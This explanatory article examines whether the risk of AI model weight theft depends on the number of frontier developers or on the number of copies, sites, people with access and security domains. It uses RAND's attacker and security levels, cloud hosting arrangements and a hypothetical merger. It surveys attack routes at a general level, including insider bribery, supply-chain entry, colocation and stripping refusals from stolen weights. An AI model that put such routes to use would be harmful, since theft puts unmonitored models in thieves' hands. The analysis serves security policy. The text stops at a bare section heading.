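# What governs the risk of AI model weight theft: the number of developers, or the number of copies and access paths

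## What model weights are and what it takes to steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months, using enormous quantities of text, until the model's output becomes useful. They then stay fixed, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.

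Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep their weights secret. They have a commercial reason to, and governments and researchers increasingly see a security reason as well, because a thief could use a powerful model to cause harm with nobody watching. There is less agreement about what governs the chance of theft. Some people count developers, reasoning that fewer companies with frontier weights would mean fewer targets. Others count the copies of the weights and the buildings that house them, the people who can reach the machines that store them, or the separately run computer environments that hold the copies.

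### A file that works anywhere

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because they contain the result of everything expensive that went into a model. It cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A rival who wanted to reproduce such a model without stealing it would need the chips, the data and the training methods. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect, and the computing power to run the model. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the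 cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a stolen training technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives its holder a working model at once.

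A copy of the weights is identical to the original, so the thief gets the same model the developer has. A model passes each request through its layers in turn, so a file with some layers missing produces nonsense. This is presumably why the threat model in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats partial theft as far less valuable than full theft. RAND's researchers were less sure and left open whether a fraction of the weights might still be useful to an attacker.

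The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. After an ordinary break-in, a company can change its passwords and cancel its keys, but it cannot disable stolen weights, which run on any suitable machine without contacting the developer. The developer may not even notice the theft, because the original weights stay in place. The stolen copy runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the thief can retrain it to remove its trained refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. After that, guarding the remaining copies achieves little, though the damage decreases over time as newer models overtake the stolen one.

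The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. RAND describes frontier models as reaching terabytes of storage and expects them to grow. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills two terabytes, which is too large to memorize or email. Anyone measuring traffic out of the data center should also be able to see a transfer of that size. The scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this property to try to slow a covert transfer from minutes or hours to days or years. But two terabytes also fit on a single hard drive, so size is much less of an obstacle to someone with physical access to the server.

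### Theft, leaks, misuse and imitation

Theft means that someone takes a copy of the weights without permission, either by breaking in from outside or by using access their job gives them. A leak begins with a copy that someone holds legitimately, as when a researcher posts a licensed copy online or an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the internet. Deliberate publication by an employee could count as either. The result is much the same in every case. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

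A customer can misuse a model through its normal interface, for example by getting a chatbot to help with a fraud, without obtaining a copy of the weights. The model runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can log the conversation, block the request or close the account. RAND's study leaves out this kind of misuse.

Imitating a model by querying it is harder to classify as weight theft. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and works backward from the answers to its weights. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover a small part of several OpenAI models, their embedding matrices (tables that link tokens to the model's internal arithmetic). The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". In distillation, the attacker trains a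 new model on the old one's answers, without trying to recover the original weights. RAND counts both techniques as ways of stealing weights, while *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* excludes distillation. The narrower definition is better for comparing copies, sites and people, because an imitator is limited by how many queries they can make, and adding servers behind the same interface doesn't give them anything new to copy.

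### Attackers and security levels

RAND ranks attackers from OC1 to OC5 by operational capacity, which depends on the people, time and money they can spend on a single operation. A system at the matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, can withstand attackers of that rank.

| | Attacker (OC) | Rough scale of one operation | Matching protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts |
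| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwarts most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Likely thwarts most of these operations |
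| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

The wording weakens toward the bottom of the table because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and because its experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are based on the judgment of about thirty specialists, some of them employees of the AI companies, and not on a count of successful and failed attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both scales and added a parallel set of levels for research ideas.

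RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs at security level 3 (SL3) because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. A developer at SL2 has therefore not prepared for theft by its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

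### Nine groups of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods a thief could use to steal model weights, and sorts them into nine groups. The vast majority are already in use against other targets, so RAND illustrates them with break-ins from other fields.

Four of the groups cover conventional hacking. First, attackers can run unauthorized code on a machine. Intruders did this to the password manager LastPass through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix was released. Second, they can compromise existing credentials, as someone did in 2022 to get into the ride-hailing company Uber by deceiving its staff with tailored messages. Third, they can undermine the access control system itself, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they forged the tokens Microsoft's cloud uses to recognize its users. Fourth, they can bypass the main security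 system. In a separate incident, attackers took user data from backups that Uber had kept in a less secure environment.

Some attacks are specific to AI, such as extraction, distillation, and exploiting flaws in the software and chips that run models. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, lets a malicious program read a graphics chip's private memory, which may contain weights.

The remaining groups depend less on flaws in the target's own software. RAND's category "nontrivial access to data or networks" includes wiretaps and the reading of stray signals. Researchers with about $3,000 of equipment recovered decryption keys from electrical emanations picked up outside the room. Unauthorized physical access can be simple. Thieves posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and fitted its computers with devices that record keystrokes. A supply chain attack reaches its victim through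 a supplier. Intruders stole financial data on the retailer Target's customers after getting in through its heating and ventilation contractor. The last group, human intelligence, targets people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because of her political views, and she was its agent inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

RAND stresses that these groups of attack vectors are often independent routes to the weights. Patching software doesn't stop a bribed engineer, and an attacker can copy a forgotten backup even if the original is well guarded. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for anyone below OC4, but a criminal gang or an insider might manage the other 30.

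The list also shows why people who agree that weights need protecting can count different things. The risk of a forgotten backup grows with the number of copies, which is why RAND wants copies kept on a limited number of monitored systems. Bribery and deception become easier as more people have access, though RAND's experts disagreed about how far a developer must cut that number. The risk that a contractor lets thieves in depends on how many separate organizations have access. The number of developers matters when a state agency wants a frontier model, because it needs only one of them to have left a weakness it can exploit.

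### Four things to count

An invented developer, Larkfield, illustrates the differences. Larkfield has one frontier model, which it trained in its own data center and serves to customers from three more. Two partner clouds, which are cloud companies that run a developer's model on machines they operate, also offer the model, each from four data centers.

The number of developers is one.

The number of copies is much larger. A replica is one complete copy of the weights, loaded on a group of chips to answer requests. Each group can serve a limited number of users at a time, so the number of replicas rises with demand. Suppose Larkfield needs 1,000 across all locations. A site is a data center that holds at least one copy, and Larkfield has 12. If each site also keeps one copy on disk for loading new replicas, there are 1,012 copies in total.

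Suppose next that 150 Larkfield employees have permissions that give them access to the weights and that each partner cloud has 100 staff who administer the machines. The number of people with access is then 150 or 350, depending on whether a host company's staff count as insiders, which is disputed. Their logins are only some of the access paths, meaning routes to the weights. Others include service accounts (logins that belong to programs), software interfaces and physical entry to machine rooms.

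A security domain is all the machines under one administrator and one set of controls, so one breach of those controls can expose them all. If Larkfield runs its four sites as a single system and each cloud does the same with its own machines, there are three domains. A company can have more than one domain. If Larkfield put its training cluster under separate administrators and controls, there would be four.

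These quantities do not rise and fall together. If five developers of Larkfield's size and layout all used the same two clouds, with the same eight data centers and the same staff, they would have 5,000 replicas in total but only 28 sites, because they would share the cloud buildings. If the clouds' staff count, 950 people would have access. There would be seven security domains, two of which would hold the weights of all five companies.

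If all frontier work moved into one company that served the same customers, the number of developers would fall from five to one. Which of the other three numbers would also fall: copies and sites, people with access, or security domains?

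## Where one developer keeps its weights and who can reach them

The number of copies, buildings and people that a merger of developers would remove depends on how each company distributes its model. Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer of the AI developer Anthropic, told the technology news site VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", the weights of the company's model Claude. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees at the time. It now offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and copies of the weights exist in many places.

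### From training to internal use

Weights first exist in the memory of a training cluster, a large group of linked chips, where they change constantly. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented data centers, observes that developers keep them in a small number of tightly managed clusters at this stage. The training software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete snapshot of the weights, to storage so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work. If Larkfield, the invented developer, keeps 40 checkpoints, it has 40 more full-size files on disk, although only the last few are likely to be nearly as good as the finished model. The engineers who run the training and the administrators of the cluster and its storage can reach these files. If Larkfield rents the cluster, some of the owner's staff may be able to as well.

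Researchers then make further copies. Some train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, while others compress it so that it costs less to run. Each version is a separate file, and any of them might satisfy a thief. The number of researchers who can take one depends on how they work. Someone who loads the file into their own program can copy it, but someone who sends questions to an internal server would first have to break into the server. According to VentureBeat, Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people whose job requires it. Such a rule could allow access to twenty people or several hundred, depending on how the company organizes its research.

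Employees usually work with a new model before its public release, so copies of an unreleased model may already be running on servers. Most of these employees can use the model but cannot copy its weights. Outside testers can have the same limited access. In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an interface, which kept the weights under control.

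### Public service on rented machines

Serving a model to the public requires far more copies of its weights than research does, and often puts those copies on another company's machines. Jain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a developer rents chips in data centers owned by a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. When a server starts, it loads the weights into its main memory and then into the memory of its chips, where they stay for as long as the service runs. The developer controls the software on the server, and the cloud company controls the hardware, the network and the building.

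Both the developer's staff and the cloud company's staff can therefore reach each machine. The developer's engineers can log in to the software. The cloud company's technicians have physical access to the hardware, and its administrators run the systems underneath the developer's software. The cloud's other customers share parts of the network, racks and, in some configurations, the same physical machines.

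Each server also needs permission to fetch the weight file when it starts, and developers typically grant this through a service account. Anyone who took over that account could fetch the file too.

### Who operates the servers at each cloud

Developers also let cloud companies sell their models to the clouds' customers. According to the companies' documentation, the cloud company runs both the hardware and the software in some of these arrangements, while in others the developer keeps control of the software.

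| Service | Who operates it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's machines |
| Amazon Bedrock, including Claude | AWS | AWS's machines |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS's machines, with an exception for older customer workspaces |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google's machines |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google's machines |
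| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's machines |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure" |

*Data protection*, a page in AWS's manual for Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, describes who controls the weights. AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in the account, presumably including the weights.

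Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic staff have no access to the servers running Claude there, so they could not steal the weights from Bedrock. Anthropic's ability to detect a theft there is also limited, because model providers cannot see Bedrock's logs. The AWS rule against provider access applies to model providers in general, with no exception for OpenAI, whose models Bedrock also offers. OpenAI presumably has no login to the Bedrock accounts that hold its models.

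Anthropic and AWS both use the phrase "zero operator access" for Bedrock, but neither use establishes how many AWS administrators could reach a stored copy of the weights. Anthropic uses it to mean that Anthropic's own personnel are locked out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* uses it as the name of a data security model, with exceptions for particular AI models, in a passage about customers' inputs and outputs.

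Microsoft has a similar role for OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft says it hosts the models in its Azure environment, where they do not interact with services that OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT. It also says that employees who view customer conversations its systems have flagged for possible abuse must use special workstations and get a manager's approval for each request. Those controls protect customers' data, and Microsoft's description doesn't cover the people who can reach the weights.

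In October 2023, OpenAI wrote, in a passage VentureBeat quoted, that it did not distribute "proprietary and unreleased" weights "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". If that statement covered every model whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, it no longer describes the company's practice, because at least some of those models are now on Bedrock. If it covered only models OpenAI had not yet launched, it could still be accurate. Either way, the number of outside companies that hold weights for OpenAI's commercial models has gone from one to at least two, while the number of developers has stayed the same.

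Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft is unusual because customers can choose where the model runs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options within Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models. One runs on Azure machines and the other on "Anthropic infrastructure", and Anthropic operates both. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported on the new Azure option in June 2026, and Microsoft presented it as building on a partnership that Microsoft, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in November 2025. The Azure option covers seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry. The other eleven, including every version of Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic infrastructure.

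A customer can therefore buy Claude from Microsoft without Microsoft holding a copy for that purpose. It is less clear whether the weights stay in a building Anthropic controls. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, which describes a second way to buy Claude through Amazon, says the models run on "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" and explains that Anthropic uses AWS's infrastructure to run them. So "Anthropic-managed" can include machines in Amazon's data centers, and "Hosted on Anthropic" in Foundry may mean something similar.

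Claude Platform on AWS has its own pool of computing capacity, separate from Bedrock and from the service Anthropic sells directly. For customer workspaces created before September 18, 2026, Anthropic may also run the model outside AWS. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions. Google operates one through Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic manages the other, but its *Claude on Google Cloud* says this version also runs on Google's machines.

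Security domains are harder to count when two companies share control of a deployment. On Bedrock, AWS controls the software, the accounts and the hardware, so a thief only has to defeat AWS's controls. When Anthropic runs Claude on Azure, Anthropic controls the software and Microsoft controls the machines. An intruder could try to get in through either company, and neither can secure the part the other controls.

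Restricting who may use a model doesn't restrict where its weights are stored. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to a limited set of customers, who have no access to the weights, and in Foundry it keeps the model off Azure. But AWS serves the model through Bedrock and Google serves it through Agent Platform, so both companies run servers that hold the weights.

### What a list of regions shows

Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, each a group of buildings in one area. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions, in 20 countries, where customers can use Claude on Bedrock, but these regions may not all hold the weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from Claude's availability that its weights were in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.

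The list shows that at least seven of the 27 regions must hold a Claude model: Tokyo, Melbourne, Stockholm, Ireland, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. These regions can answer a request without sending it elsewhere. Anthropic marks all 27 regions as "Global", which means that AWS can send a request to any available region with the model. A customer in Cape Town may get an answer from a server in another country, so there need not be a copy of Claude in South Africa. Ten regions have only this kind of access. Another ten also belong to a geographic group, such as the European Union or Japan, within which AWS can route requests.

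Between seven and 27 of the listed Bedrock regions therefore have a copy. The number of sites could be higher, since a region usually contains several data centers. The number of regions is also a poor measure of how many teams administer the copies. If Anthropic has a deployment account in all 27 regions, the same AWS team owns all 27 accounts. Anthropic's list also leaves out its two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Bedrock serves through a different interface.

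Google's documentation has become less informative about where Claude models are kept as the models have become more capable. Customers can tie Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models to a single named region. For newer models they can choose only the United States, the European Union or the whole world, and Google decides which region answers. The newest models must therefore be in at least one region in both the United States and the European Union, but the options don't show how many. The locations of OpenAI's models on Azure are also hard to determine, because Microsoft may process a "Global" request in any geography where it has deployed the model.

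Habryka's inference about Microsoft seems to have been premature. In an April question on Microsoft's support forum, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, Sondre (2026) wrote that Claude in Foundry was running on Anthropic's infrastructure, not Azure. A forum post is weak evidence on its own, but this one quoted Anthropic's documentation, and the launch of the Azure option two months later fits it. Claude's presence in Microsoft's catalog became evidence that Microsoft's data centers hold the weights only in June, and only for the seven models that run on Azure.

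### How many replicas

No frontier developer publishes the number of replicas it runs. An outsider can estimate it by dividing the number of chips that serve the model by the number of chips each replica needs:

replicas = chips serving the model ÷ chips per replica

Larkfield's 1,000 replicas could come from 72,000 chips in groups of 72. The number of chips serving a model is hard to find out because the developer also uses its chips for training, research and serving other models, so its total chip purchases give only an upper limit.

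The second input, the number of chips per replica, has a minimum because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Microsoft states that Claude runs in Azure on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems, whose chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each. A two-terabyte model would nearly fill seven chips (2,000 divided by 288 is about 6.9), leaving almost no room for the conversations in progress, so eight is a more plausible minimum. NVIDIA also sells these chips in racks of 72, and a developer might spread one replica across a whole rack to answer more people at once.

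With eight chips per replica, Larkfield's 72,000 chips would hold 9,000 copies of the model instead of 1,000. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would roughly halve the minimum number of chips per replica again. Even someone who knows exactly how many chips serve the model can therefore estimate the number of copies from published specifications only to within a factor of ten or so. That number also changes during the day if a developer starts and stops replicas as demand changes.

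A thief who managed to read one chip's memory in a 72-chip replica would get only a small part of the model, whereas the file on disk from which a site loads its replicas contains all of it. Larkfield has 12 such files, and would still have 12 if it went from 1,000 replicas to 9,000.

### Shared buildings and private installations

The cloud company that runs a server may not own the building. In colocation, several companies rent space for their own racks in the same data center and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare, put colocation at more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. Most computing capacity, and probably most frontier weights, therefore seems to be in buildings with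 a single occupant. But a fifth is still a large share, and demand is pushing companies to take whatever space they can get.

Colocation increases the number of people who can reach the machines or get near them. Shah and Feldman say that short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance, including swapping servers. A contractor or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. The landlord controls the doors and cameras, and rarely publicizes who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, but they cite no case of this happening.

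In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited where companies could store model weights, set safeguards for the data centers, and required weights to be kept on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead. How thoroughly a developer checks the other companies using its data centers now depends largely on its own contracts.

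Government customers often need facilities that aren't shared. Anthropic directs customers who need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 approval to Bedrock, because AWS alone operates it. FedRAMP High is the US government's strictest general security standard for cloud services, and IL4 and IL5 are Defense Department levels for sensitive but unclassified information. Classified work also requires networks with no connection to the public internet.

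Some developers install their models on the customer's own premises. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Google sells a version of its cloud, with its Gemini models, that runs inside a customer's data center and can operate without any outside connection. An installation like this adds one site and only a few replicas, but it can add an administrator, controls and a group of people with access that no other copy has. Sealing off the network makes it much harder to steal the weights remotely, but it also makes it harder for the developer to see what happens to them.

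### How many people that makes

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people can reach one developer's weights. The figure of "thousands" comes from an argument between Habryka and Anthropic employees, in the comments under his post, about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out Anthropic's own safety and security rules. The policy has a category for insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. People disagree about whether that category includes the cloud companies' staff. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it did, whereas he and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100.

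An Anthropic employee replied that he did not think thousands of people at the company's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that more people inside Anthropic than outside would fall under the definition. Habryka answered that almost nobody at a partner has authorized access, but that this was beside the point because he was counting everyone with physical or digital access to the machines, including data center executives who could more or less walk up to them.

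Habryka and the employee could both be right, because they were counting different things. A technician who replaces failed parts has no permission to read the weights and may not know which model a server is running, but can physically reach the machine. Larkfield's 100 administrators at each partner cloud are people with logins. Adding the technicians, security guards and contractors who can enter the eight cloud data centers could easily multiply that figure. Neither Habryka nor the employee gave a count from access records.

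## The view that the number of developers sets the risk

Some people think the risk of weight theft depends on the number of developers. They argue that each company has its own security controls, staff, suppliers and habits, and a separate model worth stealing, so fewer companies would mean less risk. Developers are also much easier to count than copies or people with access, because anyone can list the companies that train frontier models.

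### The case for fewer developers

This argument comes up most often in the debate about whether Western AI companies should combine into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. The research organization Forethought examined the security side of the question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It used the term "attack surface", meaning all the points where an intruder could try to get in. Forethought wrote that a single project would mean "fewer security systems that could be compromised or fail", and perhaps fewer models to protect. Each company can make its own mistakes in setting up logins, networks and building passes, and each chooses its own contractors. A second company also trains a second model, which a thief might accept in place of the first.

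Forethought also expected one project to have more money for security than any of the companies it replaced, and better access to government protection. Some security work costs about the same however large the developer is. One team can build software that detects unusual copying of weights and install it at every site its company runs, whereas five separate developers would need five teams.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger claim in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). In chapter IV, *The Project*, he predicted that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by about 2027 or 2028. He wrote that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

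Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, explains why he expected competing labs to protect their weights poorly. If security measures slow a lab's research by 10 percent, the lab falls behind rivals that skip them. Each lab so has a reason to skip them, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay. RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) described the same pressure in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* and added that a developer has less reason to invest in security if it believes its peers aren't investing.

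The best argument for counting developers is that having more competing companies puts pressure on each of them to hurry, which weakens its security. A merger would remove the pressure between the companies that merged, but foreign competitors could still push a single national project to hurry.

Aschenbrenner also reported that an unnamed security expert thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI system if that were its top priority, even after a crash program by private companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. This is one person's judgment, and it concerns who runs the defense more than how many developers there are. A government could provide guards, intelligence and vetting to three companies as well as to one. Forethought saw no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several projects,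 though it noted that its researchers were not experts on this.

The other advantage claimed for having few developers is easier supervision. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single project, includes the concern that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. Under the strictest of the four systems that Mitch and colleagues compared, developers of high-risk models would register them, submit security plans and file quarterly risk reports. Officials would audit and inspect each company, and government testers would try to break in, so every additional developer would add to the work.

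But governments already supervise large numbers of organizations. US security rules cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health care providers, and there are far more health care providers than there will ever be frontier developers. Mitch and colleagues found that such systems left more gaps when their requirements, checks or penalties were weak. They also warned that strict standards could keep smaller companies out of the market, which would reduce the number of developers.

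### How unevenly developers protect their weights

The number of developers matters more if some protect their weights much worse than others, since a thief can then choose the easiest target. Most of the evidence comes from what companies have published about their own security.

Mitch and colleagues examined the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and found that the companies drew on various outside standards, including RAND's security levels, a US government catalog of security controls and an auditing standard written by accountants. The frameworks also differed on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection, and on which controls to add at that point. Mitch and colleagues concluded that security was probably uneven across the industry.

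The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes the safety frameworks of twelve developers side by side. The framework of G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, has four levels, the third of which calls for encryption and for access controls that require more than one person. The tiers in Nvidia's framework mainly determine who must document, review or approve a risk assessment. The two summaries show roughly how G42 plans to protect a dangerous model, but not how Nvidia does.

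Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such differences in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed a set of eight commitments, one of which was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three were about weights: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, whether it had a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to relevant staff. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

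The average score for protecting weights was 17 percent, compared with 53 percent across all the commitments. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above it. An average of 17 percent works out to 8 of 48 possible points, so those five earned about half of the 15 points available to them.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero if they found no adequate document, so a company with good security would score zero if it published nothing about it. They acknowledged that a company might keep quiet for security reasons. Meta scored zero despite its commitment to limit access to unreleased weights. It also published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had less to protect. Several other companies with zeros, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not known for training frontier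 models, and the researchers thought the commitment was a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the risk-management organization SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent.

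Most of those 65 criteria concern matters other than theft, such as how a company identifies and measures risks and who makes decisions. Protection against theft falls under "risk treatment", along with measures against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. A company could therefore have a high overall score and mediocre protection for its weights. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the best practices combined would have scored 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues also cautioned that they had graded whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and that documents may not match what companies do.

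One finding by Stelling and colleagues does support Aschenbrenner's argument about competition. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers thought could let standards weaken across the industry.

These researchers showed that developers make very different public promises, but none of the researchers tested a company's defenses. Developers whose promises differ so much probably don't protect their weights equally well, though the size of the difference in protection is unknown.

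The number of developers that matter is also smaller than the number that score badly on security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one available for free. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best secret models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A company with poor security may therefore add almost nothing to the risk if its secret model is a year behind the leaders, but it adds a lot if its model is near the front.

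### What a merger would change

If the number of developers sets the risk, merging two of them should reduce it. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, the labs had not merged by May 2026, so the example here has to be hypothetical.

Suppose Larkfield merges with a rival, Dunmore. Like Larkfield, Dunmore has one model, 1,000 replicas, four data centers of its own and 150 employees with access to the weights. Both companies use the same two partner clouds, in the same eight data centers, where the same 200 cloud staff administer the machines. Each data center keeps one file on disk for every model it serves.

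The merged company could do either of two things:

- **Keep both models.** It leaves each model on its existing machines, under its existing controls. All 300 employees get access to both models, and the company hires 50 more people to coordinate the two systems.
- **Retire Dunmore's model.** It moves Dunmore's customers to Larkfield's model, closes Dunmore's four data centers and cuts the number of employees with access to 200. Larkfield's sites and the clouds have room for the extra replicas.

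| | Before the merger | Keep both models | Retire Dunmore's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Models | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Replicas | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Copies on disk | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Sites | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Partner clouds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| People with access, including cloud staff | 500 | 550 | 400 |
| Security domains | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the company keeps both models, the number of developers halves and nothing else improves. The same customers get the same models from the same buildings, and more people have access. The change is worse for Larkfield's model than the totals suggest, because 350 people could reach it before the merger, including cloud staff, and now 550 can. Someone who tricks a Dunmore engineer into giving up a password might now get Larkfield's weights as well.

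Retiring Dunmore's model reduces the risk because a thief has one model to target instead of two, in fewer buildings, and fewer people to bribe or deceive. There are still 2,000 replicas, though, because the number of customers hasn't changed. The reduction also depends on deleting every file, checkpoint and backup of the retired model, since its weights are as useful to a thief after the merger as before.

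The table leaves out the quality of the controls, which could matter more than anything in it. Suppose Larkfield is at SL3, where it can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and Dunmore is at SL2. Moving everything to Larkfield's controls would eliminate the weaker set. But the merged company might choose Dunmore's controls because they are cheaper or interfere less with research. The table would be the same either way, but with Dunmore's controls, Larkfield's model would be easier to steal than before the merger.

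Neither version of the merger improves security at the two clouds, which still hold the weights and employ the same administrators. Likewise, if OpenAI and Anthropic merged and kept all their sales channels, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all still be involved. A merger would remove a host only if the new company stopped using a cloud that just one of the developers had used. Supervision would get only somewhat easier, because officials would have one developer to deal with but would still need to inspect the clouds.

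Forethought reached much the same conclusion about a single Western project. It pointed out that some of the attack surface, such as the number of security systems, grows with the number of projects, while the rest, such as people and buildings, grows with the projects' combined size. A single project could therefore have more attack surface than the companies it replaced if it were sufficiently larger than all of them together. That could happen if a government merged the labs to speed them up, and hired more people and built more facilities to do so.

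Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on more than merging developers. He wanted data centers with no outside connection, guarded like the most secure military bases, and he insisted that the machines that run models need the same protection as those that train them. Machines cut off from the internet couldn't serve the public, so the project would probably have far fewer copies and sites than today's companies. Much of the added security would come from not serving the public, which a government could also require of several developers.

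A single project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expected it to draw more serious attacks, and sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took no position on whether to centralize, but warned in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the current arrangement does.

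Forethought couldn't say whether the stronger defenses would outweigh the stronger attacks, but it thought centralizing was more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China. Better security would put the weights out of reach of some attackers, but China has the resources to keep trying, and a single project would give it more reason to.

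## The view that the number of copies and sites sets the risk

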